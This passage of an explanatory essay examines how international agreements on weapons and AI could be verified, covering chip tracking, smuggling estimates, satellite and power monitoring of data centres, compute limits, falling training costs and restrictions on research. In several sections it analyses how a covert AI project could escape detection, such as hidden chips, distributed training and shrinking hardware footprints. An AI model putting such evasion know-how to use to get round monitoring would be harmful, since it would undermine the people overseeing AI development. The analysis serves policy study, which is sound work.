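The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection agency like the IAEA. States are supposed to exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, and a support unit of a few people handles the paperwork. Nobody has the right to inspect a laboratory to check a report. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

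From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it, arguing that inspections would not catch determined cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. The first objection is partly right. Bacteria multiply, so inspectors cannot track them by weight as they can plutonium, and vaccine research may use the same microbes and equipment as weapons research. But inspections can be useful without proving guilt. If a site's purchases and staff don't match its stated purpose, inspectors have reason to investigate further, as they did when Iraq could not account for its growth medium.

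In December 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it, with verification on the agenda. The group's August 2025 session ended without agreement. The following month President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The convention still has no verification body, and its next review conference is due no later than 2027.

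### Large footprints, small footprints and informants

The cases suggest a rough ranking.

| Activity | Visible from outside? | Distinct from lawful work? | Early warning? | People involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a nuclear weapon | Yes, worldwide | Very | No, the weapon already exists | Many |
| Making plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Usually | Often only to someone inside | Yes, often by years | Usually hundreds or thousands |
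| Running a large state biological programme | Buildings, but not their purpose | Poorly | Possibly by years | Thousands |
| Developing a biological weapon in a small group | Hardly | Poorly | Perhaps none before people fall ill | A few to a few dozen |

Screening orders for synthetic DNA could make some biological projects more visible, but only those that buy it.

Informants mattered so often because they could explain what other people had only seen. Satellites had photographed the Syrian building, and thousands of people knew about the deaths in Sverdlovsk, but outsiders lacked somebody who knew what was going on inside the facilities. An informant can also tell inspectors which room to search, which helps a great deal when a country has thousands of suspicious buildings.

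But a large staff does not guarantee a leak. The Iraqi defectors of 1991 fled after their government had lost a war, and many of the programme's 20,000 workers probably knew only that they were building or running a factory. Fear and ignorance both make exposure less likely than the earlier calculation implies. Some secrets come out only when a government falls, as in Syria and Romania. Romania's new leaders told the IAEA in 1992 about secret plutonium work under the old regime.

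Informants can also be wrong, or lie. An Iraqi exile codenamed Curveball invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used it to argue for invading Iraq in 2003. Baute warns that anyone can embellish such stories and that inspectors could have settled many of the concerns that defectors raised. By March 2003 the IAEA had carried out 247 inspections at 147 Iraqi sites and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, which in fact did not exist. A guardian that acted on every accusation would therefore do serious harm. Besides exposing secret programmes, inspections can protect states that have been falsely accused.

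The record also overstates how well secret programmes are detected, because it leaves out any that nobody ever found. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before its president disclosed them in 1993. Foreign governments had suspected a programme since the 1970s but did not stop it. A handful of cases is too few to show that anyone could reach the detection rates a guardian might need, such as missing no more than one project in 2,000.

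For nuclear weapons, the claim that only near-total monitoring would work still looks weak. Making the material requires large facilities, inspectors can recognize it from microscopic traces, and many of the worst failures happened when nobody had the right to enter the building or nobody shared what they knew. Those failures are reasons to improve access and cooperation between governments, neither of which requires watching whole populations. A small biological project is much harder to detect because it may leave hardly any physical traces, and with only a few people aware of it, an informant is much less likely to come forward.

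## What gives away a secret AI project

A secret attempt to build one of the world's most capable AI systems would, for now, be easier to detect than a germ laboratory. Like a uranium plant, it would need so much equipment that buying or housing it unnoticed would be hard. By 2025, the leading machines for training AI each had more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and used as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

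In some ways, a secret AI project would still be harder for inspectors to detect than a secret uranium project. AI leaves no trace like the radioactive particles that inspectors can wipe off a wall, and a chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. The number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability also falls every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same.

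### Following the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart advise governments to track chips from the factory onwards and not to count on finding secret data centres. Their main reasons are that few companies can make the chips, that a hidden data centre may be hard to spot, and that several separate data centres can increasingly work as one. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors at its factories could count most of the new supply before anyone could hide it.

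Governments would then have to track where the chips went. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech method in which inspectors visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leaves. In a high-tech version, each chip proves its approximate location by exchanging signals with servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Governments could start the visits immediately. Location checks would need new chips or an added processor, and probably better protection against tampering than chips have now.

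Nuclear inspectors look for missing plutonium by subtracting what they find from the recorded amount. The same method works better for chips, because inspectors can count them exactly. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. The gap gives investigators a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show where the missing processors are, and no court has found that they went to China.

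Factory records also start too late to cover chips already in use, and sales records may show only the first buyer. Governments have begun to ask for more information. In January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to run bank-style identity checks on certain customers, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends such rules.

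### How many chips have gone astray

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so the amount of smuggling gives some idea of how well a government can control them. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is AI hardware with the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's.

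Epoch AI's researchers reached the figure of 660,000 by averaging two sets of simulations. The first started with the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had been diverted, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. After allowing for false allegations, chips that never arrived and smuggling that nobody had noticed, the researchers got a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by how much each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000.

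The weakest part of the estimate is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI put this at a median of 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. These figures agree fairly well with Epoch AI's, but the agreement is less reassuring than it would be if the estimates were independent, because Epoch AI and the ChinaTalk analyst both drew on the think tank's estimate.

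Even the low end of the range would supply almost three projects of 100,000 chips each. A guardian that needed to find all but one hidden project in 2,000 could not rely on controls that let this many chips through. But export controls are a poor model of a treaty. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and the Chinese government has no duty to help American investigators find them. Some of the smuggled chips may be in large data centres that Chinese officials know about and could declare under a treaty. The estimate mostly shows what happens when only the exporting country enforces the rules.

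### Buildings, cooling and power

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. Its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling brings this to about 1.3 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips draw about 130 megawatts. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis provides a rough check, with 200,000 chips and a capacity of about 300 megawatts, or 150 megawatts per 100,000 chips.

A site of this size has large equipment outdoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what an analyst can look for in images sharp enough to show objects half a metre across: cooling towers with rows of big round fans, backup generators lined up along the walls, and substations that appear as grey lots full of thin steel frames. A huge building with only lorries around it is probably a warehouse.

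An observer can estimate how many chips a data center holds from its cooling equipment. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so an observer who counts the fans and knows roughly how much heat each cooling unit removes can estimate how much power the building could use. For Colossus, this method gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that would be enough for 133,000 to 333,000 chips. This estimate is precise enough to identify a giant project but not to detect that 20,000 chips are missing.

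Pictures can also show that a company has exaggerated its progress or breached its permits. The builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structure was complete, although a satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. At Colossus, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when xAI had permits for 15. After residents complained, the company began to remove the extra turbines.

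In both cases people already knew where to look. The same study warns that analysts may be unable to find even a very large data centre from scratch, because the buildings look too ordinary, and that smaller ones can occupy existing offices or factories. Epoch AI's researchers therefore combine satellite images with building permits and other local documents, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes. In November 2025 their survey covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI compute delivered worldwide. By late November 2026 Epoch AI listed 96 sites with a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, including 15.1 for the computers themselves, but did not update its estimate of the share of worldwide compute covered.

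The original 15 percent is not a detection rate, because much of the other 85 percent was not hidden. A small team that relies on public records and commercial images also has far fewer resources than an intelligence agency. But most of the sites are in the United States, where many permits are public, and the same method would work much less well in a country whose government wanted to keep a project secret.

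Electricity use can show that a building is busy, which an ordinary photograph can't. Power companies record how much their customers use, and heat-detecting satellites may be able to show whether a data centre is running. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can distinguish objects 3.5 metres apart. But other industries also use more than 100 megawatts at a single site, so high consumption doesn't identify an AI project by itself. A meter also can't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work warns that indirect methods are hard to make reliable against an opponent trying to defeat them.

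### Six layers of checks

No single trace is enough, so researchers have looked for combinations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement largely independently of the others.

| Layer | What it would examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | The chip's own record of its work | Unsolved technical problems, and old chips may need replacing |
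| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals, compared with the declared work | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
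| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacked computers | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The technology in the first three layers is the least ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade it until engineers make substantial progress, whereas states could start using the other three layers with relatively little preparation. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. They also limit their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly so that governments would not need to intrude on smaller users.

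Sensors and network taps are most useful in data centres that inspectors can enter, and inspectors cannot install them in a building they don't know about. A staff member might tell them about it, as informants did in several of the nuclear and biological cases. In an online discussion of how to slow AI, one participant guessed that espionage had a better than 70 percent chance of exposing a secret national project. Those odds might well deter a government, but they are far below the reliability that a guardian might need.

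There may also be fewer informants. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that AI workers could make it much easier to keep a large engineering project secret, since fewer humans would have to know about it. An AI might report a violation if its developers had trained it to respect international agreements. Scher and Thiergart think such training is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for more advanced ones.

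Some buildings are known but closed to outsiders. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors in AI laboratories. One reader objected that no national security agency would want to open its classified sites. The reply was that tracking the movement of chips could show whether such a site had received enough of them to matter, and that other countries could punish a refusal. Iran has similarly refused access to nuclear inspectors.

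### Limits on training and on chips

A treaty would need a definition of what inspectors should be looking for. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's proposal for a worldwide halt led by the United States and China, define it by the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is forbidden.
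- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it requires approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without asking.

The agreement's higher limit would have forbidden DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The proposal also bans anyone from keeping the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

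The limit on chips makes the limit on training easier to enforce. Suppose an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed. A thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, but 16 would take about five years. A group that kept to the chip limit would therefore have to run its machines for years to break the training limit, which it could hardly do by accident.

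Inspectors can use the same arithmetic at a known data centre, a method called compute accounting. A site with 10,000 H100s supplies 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 95 percent of that time, the other 360,000 chip-hours would be enough for at most about 5 × 10²³ operations, half the forbidden amount. After a second month, the unexplained time would add up to slightly more than 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors therefore have to keep a running total and account for a larger share of the time at larger sites.

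Sixteen chips fit in two ordinary servers and draw about 20 kilowatts, so satellites won't find them. Scher and colleagues would rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence agencies, power monitoring, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Many universities and small companies would presumably have to move their machines to monitored sites. Inspectors would have reason to enter many more premises than under a rule aimed at clusters of 100,000 chips, though this is still far from watching everyone, since most people own no such machines.

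Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They warn that better methods of developing AI could weaken it, so it also restricts some research.

### The missing 1.5 percent

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, recommends a less restrictive arrangement. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of chips and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies would keep training new models there under a gradually rising limit, and superintelligence would arrive only around 2040.

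The Plan A scenario estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario. Most chips are in enormous data centres, and investigators could trace many of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarized the plan for a podcast, estimate that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

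Accounting for 98.5 percent of the world's compute would be difficult. If 3 percent has been smuggled into China, investigators would have to find at least half of that, even if they could account for every other chip on Earth. Meeting the target would still leave up to 1.5 percent unaccounted for. Epoch AI's estimates imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 1.5 percent would be about 330,000, enough for three projects of 100,000 chips each. The total would be much bigger by the time of an agreement.

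Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that governments could get so far in about three years. He points out that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary inspection systems do not exist yet and some essential work has not begun. Each side would also have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, as well as the inspectors and their equipment. His objection is fair about the schedule but weaker against the idea that most chips are traceable, because he accepts that large data centres and chip factories are easier to observe than ordinary software development.

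The AI Futures Project assumes that a government might hide the last 1.5 percent and use it to train the most dangerous military AI it could. It calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A reader added that most chips fail after about five years of use, so a hidden project that could not replace them would shrink. That lifetime is the reader's understanding, not a measured figure, but any project that has to keep buying chips gives investigators more chances to find it.

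### How the footprint shrinks

All these limits protect less as developers learn to do more with the same chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training a model of fixed ability takes about a sixth as much compute as it did a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* explains how researchers make such estimates. They place many models on one scale of ability, compare their scores with the compute used to train them, and attribute the improvement that extra compute can't explain to better software.

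The compute needed to train an equivalent model falls by a factor of 6 each year. After three years it has fallen by a factor of 216, so a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 5 × 10²³, which is below the limit of 10²⁴ in MIRI's proposal. At the speed assumed above, the original training run takes 29 days on 100,000 H100s. Three years later, 463 H100s could train an equivalent model in the same time, drawing 0.6 megawatts instead of 130.

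The result depends heavily on the yearly rate:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | H100s needed after three years | Power draw | H100s needed after five years | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 12,500 | 16 MW | 3,125 | 4 MW |
| Threefold | 3,700 | 5 MW | 410 | 0.5 MW |
| Sixfold | 463 | 0.6 MW | 13 | 0.02 MW |

If efficiency doubles every year, a secret project would still need a fairly large installation after five years, but if it grows sixfold every year, the equipment would by then fall within MIRI's limit of 16 chips. Governments could lower the limit, but offsetting a sixfold yearly gain would mean cutting it from 16 chips to less than half a chip within two years. A limit on chips can therefore delay a secret project but cannot prevent one indefinitely unless efficiency gains slow down.

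Nobody knows whether the sixfold rate will continue. It is an average over past models, and some improvements may work only in very large training runs, so a small project might benefit less than the table suggests. An agreement that slowed research would also lower the rate. But recent evidence does not suggest that software has become less important. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders who misjudge the compute behind a well-known company's products would probably have more trouble using the size of a secret laboratory's building to judge what the laboratory can do.

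A sudden breakthrough would be worse for inspectors than steady progress. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a critic expected researchers to find an algorithm so efficient that it could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* includes the reply that there have been few abrupt improvements that work with far less compute than the leading models use. That record is somewhat reassuring for the next few years, but it is weak evidence about a period in which AI systems do much of the research themselves.

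Developers are also getting better at training a single model on computers in different places. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, noted in his newsletter that this weakens the common assumption in AI policy that governments can control AI by watching large data centres. For now the effect is small. The largest decentralized training run reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, according to the Astral Codex Ten post on chip regulation, and it still used specialized AI chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that governments would very probably find a secret operation of this kind if they combined several methods. Since MIRI is defending its own proposal, other researchers should test that conclusion. But Scher and Thiergart accept that governments may have to monitor even relatively small data centres, which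 would make the monitoring more extensive and intrusive.

### Catching up and overtaking

The table shows what it takes to match an old model. Overtaking the best current model is harder for a hidden project, because its competitors also benefit from better software.

Suppose a hidden project has 1.5 percent of the world's compute and one open project has the rest, about 66 times as much. If both use equally good software and efficiency improves sixfold a year, the hidden project can train roughly what the open one could train 2.3 years earlier. As long as the open project keeps improving, the hidden one stays behind. If the open project also doubles its compute every year while the hidden one gets no new chips, the open project will have more than 500 times as much compute after three years.

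In practice several companies would share the open compute. If the leading company had 15 percent of the world's total, it would have only ten times as much as the hidden project and would be about 15 months ahead. *AI 2040* spreads compute among many companies so that none becomes too powerful, which also makes a hidden project a closer competitor to each of them.

A complete halt changes the calculation more. If everyone else stops and the hidden project's software keeps improving sixfold a year, the project will catch up after 2.3 years in the first example and can then move ahead. The software might improve much more slowly in secret, since its developers could no longer copy published work. Experiments also take compute, which Kaplan called "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Still, a co-author of *AI 2040* gave the risk of a hidden project moving ahead as a reason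 to prefer slow progress to dismantling the chip industry. He argued that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little while everyone else had far more, but might gain a lot if they had almost none.

The AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade is much longer than the times in the table because it covers a different task. The table shows how long it takes to repeat something that developers have already done. The estimate is for turning a small share of the world's chips into a superintelligence that could defeat everyone else, while open projects continue to advance and governments try to slow improvements in software.

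How much a hidden AI matters to a guardian depends on what the guardian wants to prevent. A hidden AI that is two years out of date is not a rival to a guardian that keeps improving. But an AI that can help somebody make a pandemic weapon remains dangerous however far the best models advance. Suppose the first such AI takes 10²⁶ operations to train. If better algorithms cut the operations needed sixfold each year, then five years later 13 chips could train its equal within a month, and counting chips would no longer help much. An authority that wanted to delay that point would have to slow the spread of better algorithms.

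## Monitoring research, laboratories and dangerous knowledge

An authority can restrict a dangerous technology by controlling either the materials it needs or the knowledge of how to use them. Governments restrict nuclear weapons mainly by controlling materials, but if a technology's materials are as common as the glass and batteries in the "easy nukes" scenario, they can control only the knowledge.

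Better algorithms could put AI in a similar position. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty limits the size of training runs, warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if efficiency kept improving at its past rate. They doubt that anyone could monitor so many machines and think it would be wrong to try, so their treaty also restricts research.

Knowledge is much harder to guard than uranium. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and a scientist can carry an idea out of the building in her head. Inspectors also can't audit knowledge as they audit nuclear material, because nobody can measure how much knowledge has gone missing.

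### Why secrets get out

True information that poses an information hazard is often useful too. For example, knowing which mutations make a virus spread faster can help people design vaccines as well as weapons.

Independent rediscovery limits what secrecy can achieve. If one scientist can find something, others with the same training and tools probably can too. Suppose five other groups each have a 10 percent chance per year of making the same discovery. The chance that at least one of them does so is 41 percent within a year and 79 percent within three, so secrecy would delay the spread of the knowledge, but not for very long.

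Secrecy also fails because it takes only one person to break it. In Bostrom's scenario, someone who opposes the ban on nuclear physics publishes the secret, perhaps believing that the benefits outweigh the risks. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. The more people who can publish alone, the more likely it is that someone will, even if most of them think it's a bad idea.

Suppose five scientists know how to make a dangerous virus and that publishing would be a mistake. Each has an independent 20 percent chance of deciding to publish. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. With 20 scientists it is about 99 percent. If the five agreed to follow a majority vote, the chance of publication would fall to about 6 percent.

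Giving each of the five scientists a veto would create the reverse problem, since one mistaken scientist could block a harmless result. If each had a 20 percent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, somebody would block it 67 percent of the time. A vote avoids both problems, but the scientists can hold one only if they know about each other, and people who work in secret often don't.

### Szilard's moratorium

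Early in 1939, Leo Szilard asked physicists in several countries not to publish their work on nuclear fission. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. In April it published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which suggested that a chain reaction was possible. Days later, scientists in Germany told their government that nuclear explosives might be possible.

Szilard did better with Enrico Fermi, who reluctantly agreed not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a discouraging result from less pure graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them, but withholding Fermi's measurement may be the moratorium's biggest success.

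By 1940 American journals were holding back papers on fission. Georgy Flyorov noticed their absence, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb. Soviet spies were also supplying information, though Bostrom writes that without the spies the Soviet Union would have succeeded within another year or two.

Withholding one number from publication attracted much less attention than withholding a whole subject. An authority that wants to hide a field of research therefore has to start before the field becomes well known, when it has the least reason to think the field dangerous.

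### Born secret

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nearly all information about producing atomic weapons secret by default, until a federal commission chose to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the law applies from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government file.

In 1979 the government invoked the law against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, and a federal judge blocked an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer. Morland had pieced together the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified material and interviews. While the magazine was appealing, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from an amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article. Scher and colleagues note that the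 Supreme Court therefore never had to decide whether the born-secret rule violates the right to free speech.

The government probably made things worse by suing. The lawsuit drew national attention to an obscure article, and the government's argument that publication would be dangerous indicated that Morland had got important things right. The practical harm was small, because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, and that requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to obtain. A recipe that used only common materials would lack this barrier.

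### The bird flu papers and laboratory rules

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The natural virus rarely spread between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. In December the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended publishing the results without the details of the methods. The following month, flu researchers announced a voluntary pause on such work, which lasted a year.

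Officials couldn't find a workable way to give the details to vaccine makers and health agencies while keeping them from everyone else. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference. In March 2012 the advisers reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed their minds, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full that year.

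By the time the advisers met, the viruses existed and many people knew roughly how to make them. Reviewing an experiment before it starts avoids this problem. A US policy published in 2024 required institutions to do this for the riskiest federally funded work on pathogens. In May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. He also gave officials 120 days to replace the policy, a deadline they missed. His order also asked for a strategy on research without federal money, which such policies had mostly not covered.

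Separate rules require American laboratories to register if they hold certain pathogens, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, and the FBI screens the people who handle them. The government's resulting list of laboratories and people will not include someone who works in a rented room with a microbe the rules don't cover.

Checks do not stop every insider. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist authorised to work with anthrax at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people. He died before a trial could test the evidence.

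### Restricting AI research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, that helps people train it outside monitored sites, or that improves AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

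They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, partly because algorithms sometimes improve suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone equaled around two years of ordinary progress, and another discovery of that size could come with little warning.

Monitors would mainly watch people with the relevant skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Inspectors could also look for indirect evidence of forbidden research, such as an unfamiliar algorithm in a medium-sized training run, since those runs would have to use approved methods.

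Seventy thousand people is about one in 120,000 of the world's population, so this is far from watching everyone. But Scher and colleagues also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and they accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a completely different approach to AI. Checking where people work would not reveal what one of them does at home. To cover that case, governments would have to watch the larger group much more closely, and the scheme would begin to resemble mass surveillance.

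AI systems that do research are also hard to monitor. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new AI than that an existing one isn't doing forbidden research. In 2025 they did not think existing systems could contribute much to building a superintelligence. By September 2026, Amodei thought research by AI systems was the main reason that AI was advancing faster. Interviews with human researchers would reveal less as AI systems did more of the research.

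### Publishing AI research

The AI Futures Project recommends almost the opposite in *AI 2040*, where governments make AI research public, including the leading companies' code and experiments. A trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, stay secret because someone who stole them could run the model without training it. Some of the training data also stays secret.

The plan protects the weights by allowing only about one megabyte of data per second to leave the data centres where companies develop new models. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, so copying it out would take 23 days even using the whole connection. A one-megabyte description of a new algorithm would take a second, and the plan intends to let such ideas through.

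Under this plan, anyone could monitor companies by analysing their records. A company that wanted to hide a forbidden training run would have to fool every outsider who might look, without being able to predict what they would try. Outsiders could also check the regulators. Séb Krier, a critic of the plan, objected that a small elite would decide which research was permissible. The AI Futures Project answered in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that American and Chinese regulators would indeed ban some lines of research, but that all the evidence behind each ban would be public.

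Open research also lets covert projects read everything. The plan's very rough guess is that about 67 percent of progress in algorithms would reach them, compared with 14 percent if researchers had to work inside sealed sites that they could not leave. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the open projects would be 216 times as efficient after three years as at the start. If the percentages apply to the logarithm of that gain, a covert project that relied entirely on leaks would be about 37 times as efficient under the open plan, but only about twice as efficient under the sealed one.

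The AI Futures Project accepts this because it considers bad regulation more dangerous than covert projects. It also proposes that governments slow the discovery of new algorithms, so that there is less to leak. Another advantage of openness is that people looking for a covert project would know which algorithms it could be using, and so roughly what it could do with a given number of chips.

| | Restricting research | Publishing research |
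|---|---|---|
| What a monitor sees | Who the experts are, where they work and what they say in interviews | Code and experiments at declared sites |
| What a monitor misses | Small groups and unknown experts | Work at undeclared sites |
| What a covert project gains | Competitors that stand still | Most of the new algorithms |

Whether to publish or restrict AI research depends partly on the threat. If the worry is a rival superintelligence, there is a good case for publishing, because a covert project that copies the open ones stays behind them. If the worry is an AI that can help someone make a pandemic weapon, restricting research is better, provided it works, because publishing efficient algorithms would give more people access to such an AI.

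Companies and governments would also have to agree to publication. *total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, calls this "a very tall order". Publication would destroy much of the value of the companies' trade secrets and give away a large part of America's lead over China. The writer expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

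### People inside the laboratories

Whistleblowers and auditors can reveal what a laboratory does without making its work public. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid governments from punishing people who report violations, and no confidentiality agreement could stop them from reporting. Other countries would offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear safeguards contain no such protection. They are less sure about paying informants, since governments might see this as paying citizens to betray their country.

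Whistleblower protection should help most against large projects. Suppose it raises each insider's chance of reporting a violation from 1 in 1,000 per year to 1 in 100. The chance of at least one report within a year then rises from 18 percent to 87 percent in a project with 200 insiders, but only from 1 percent to about 10 percent in a project with ten.

Embedded evaluators look for violations as their job, whereas a whistleblower has to happen to discover one and then take a considerable personal risk to report it. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. The US nuclear regulator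 likewise keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily, unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisors. Amodei asked governments to require the same of other leading companies. Until they do, evaluators can inspect only the companies that let them in, which are probably not the ones most likely to hide something. Evaluators could also leak a laboratory's secrets. If a laboratory makes a dangerous discovery, somebody has to decide whom the evaluators may tell.

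### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In December 2026 two AI companies had to make such a decision. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government. They did not name the algorithms, and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's newer standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

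Anthropic publishes some such work. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on a proposed signature scheme and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

Secrecy makes more sense here than it did for the hydrogen bomb, because users can replace weak cryptography. Both companies plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027. If somebody hostile has a 5 percent chance per month of finding the same weakness, the secret has about a 74 percent chance of lasting six months and a 54 percent chance of lasting a year, so replacing the cryptography quickly makes a large difference. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that others could too, and the companies warn in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

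As in 1942, outsiders tried to infer the secret from the silence. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes some of their attempts. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a cryptography library, studied which algorithms the government's guidance singled out and inferred that the secret might be an attack on a common kind of elliptic curve, the mathematics behind much of today's web encryption. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him something similar. Other guesses were wilder. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some people online feared banks were days or weeks from being exposed.

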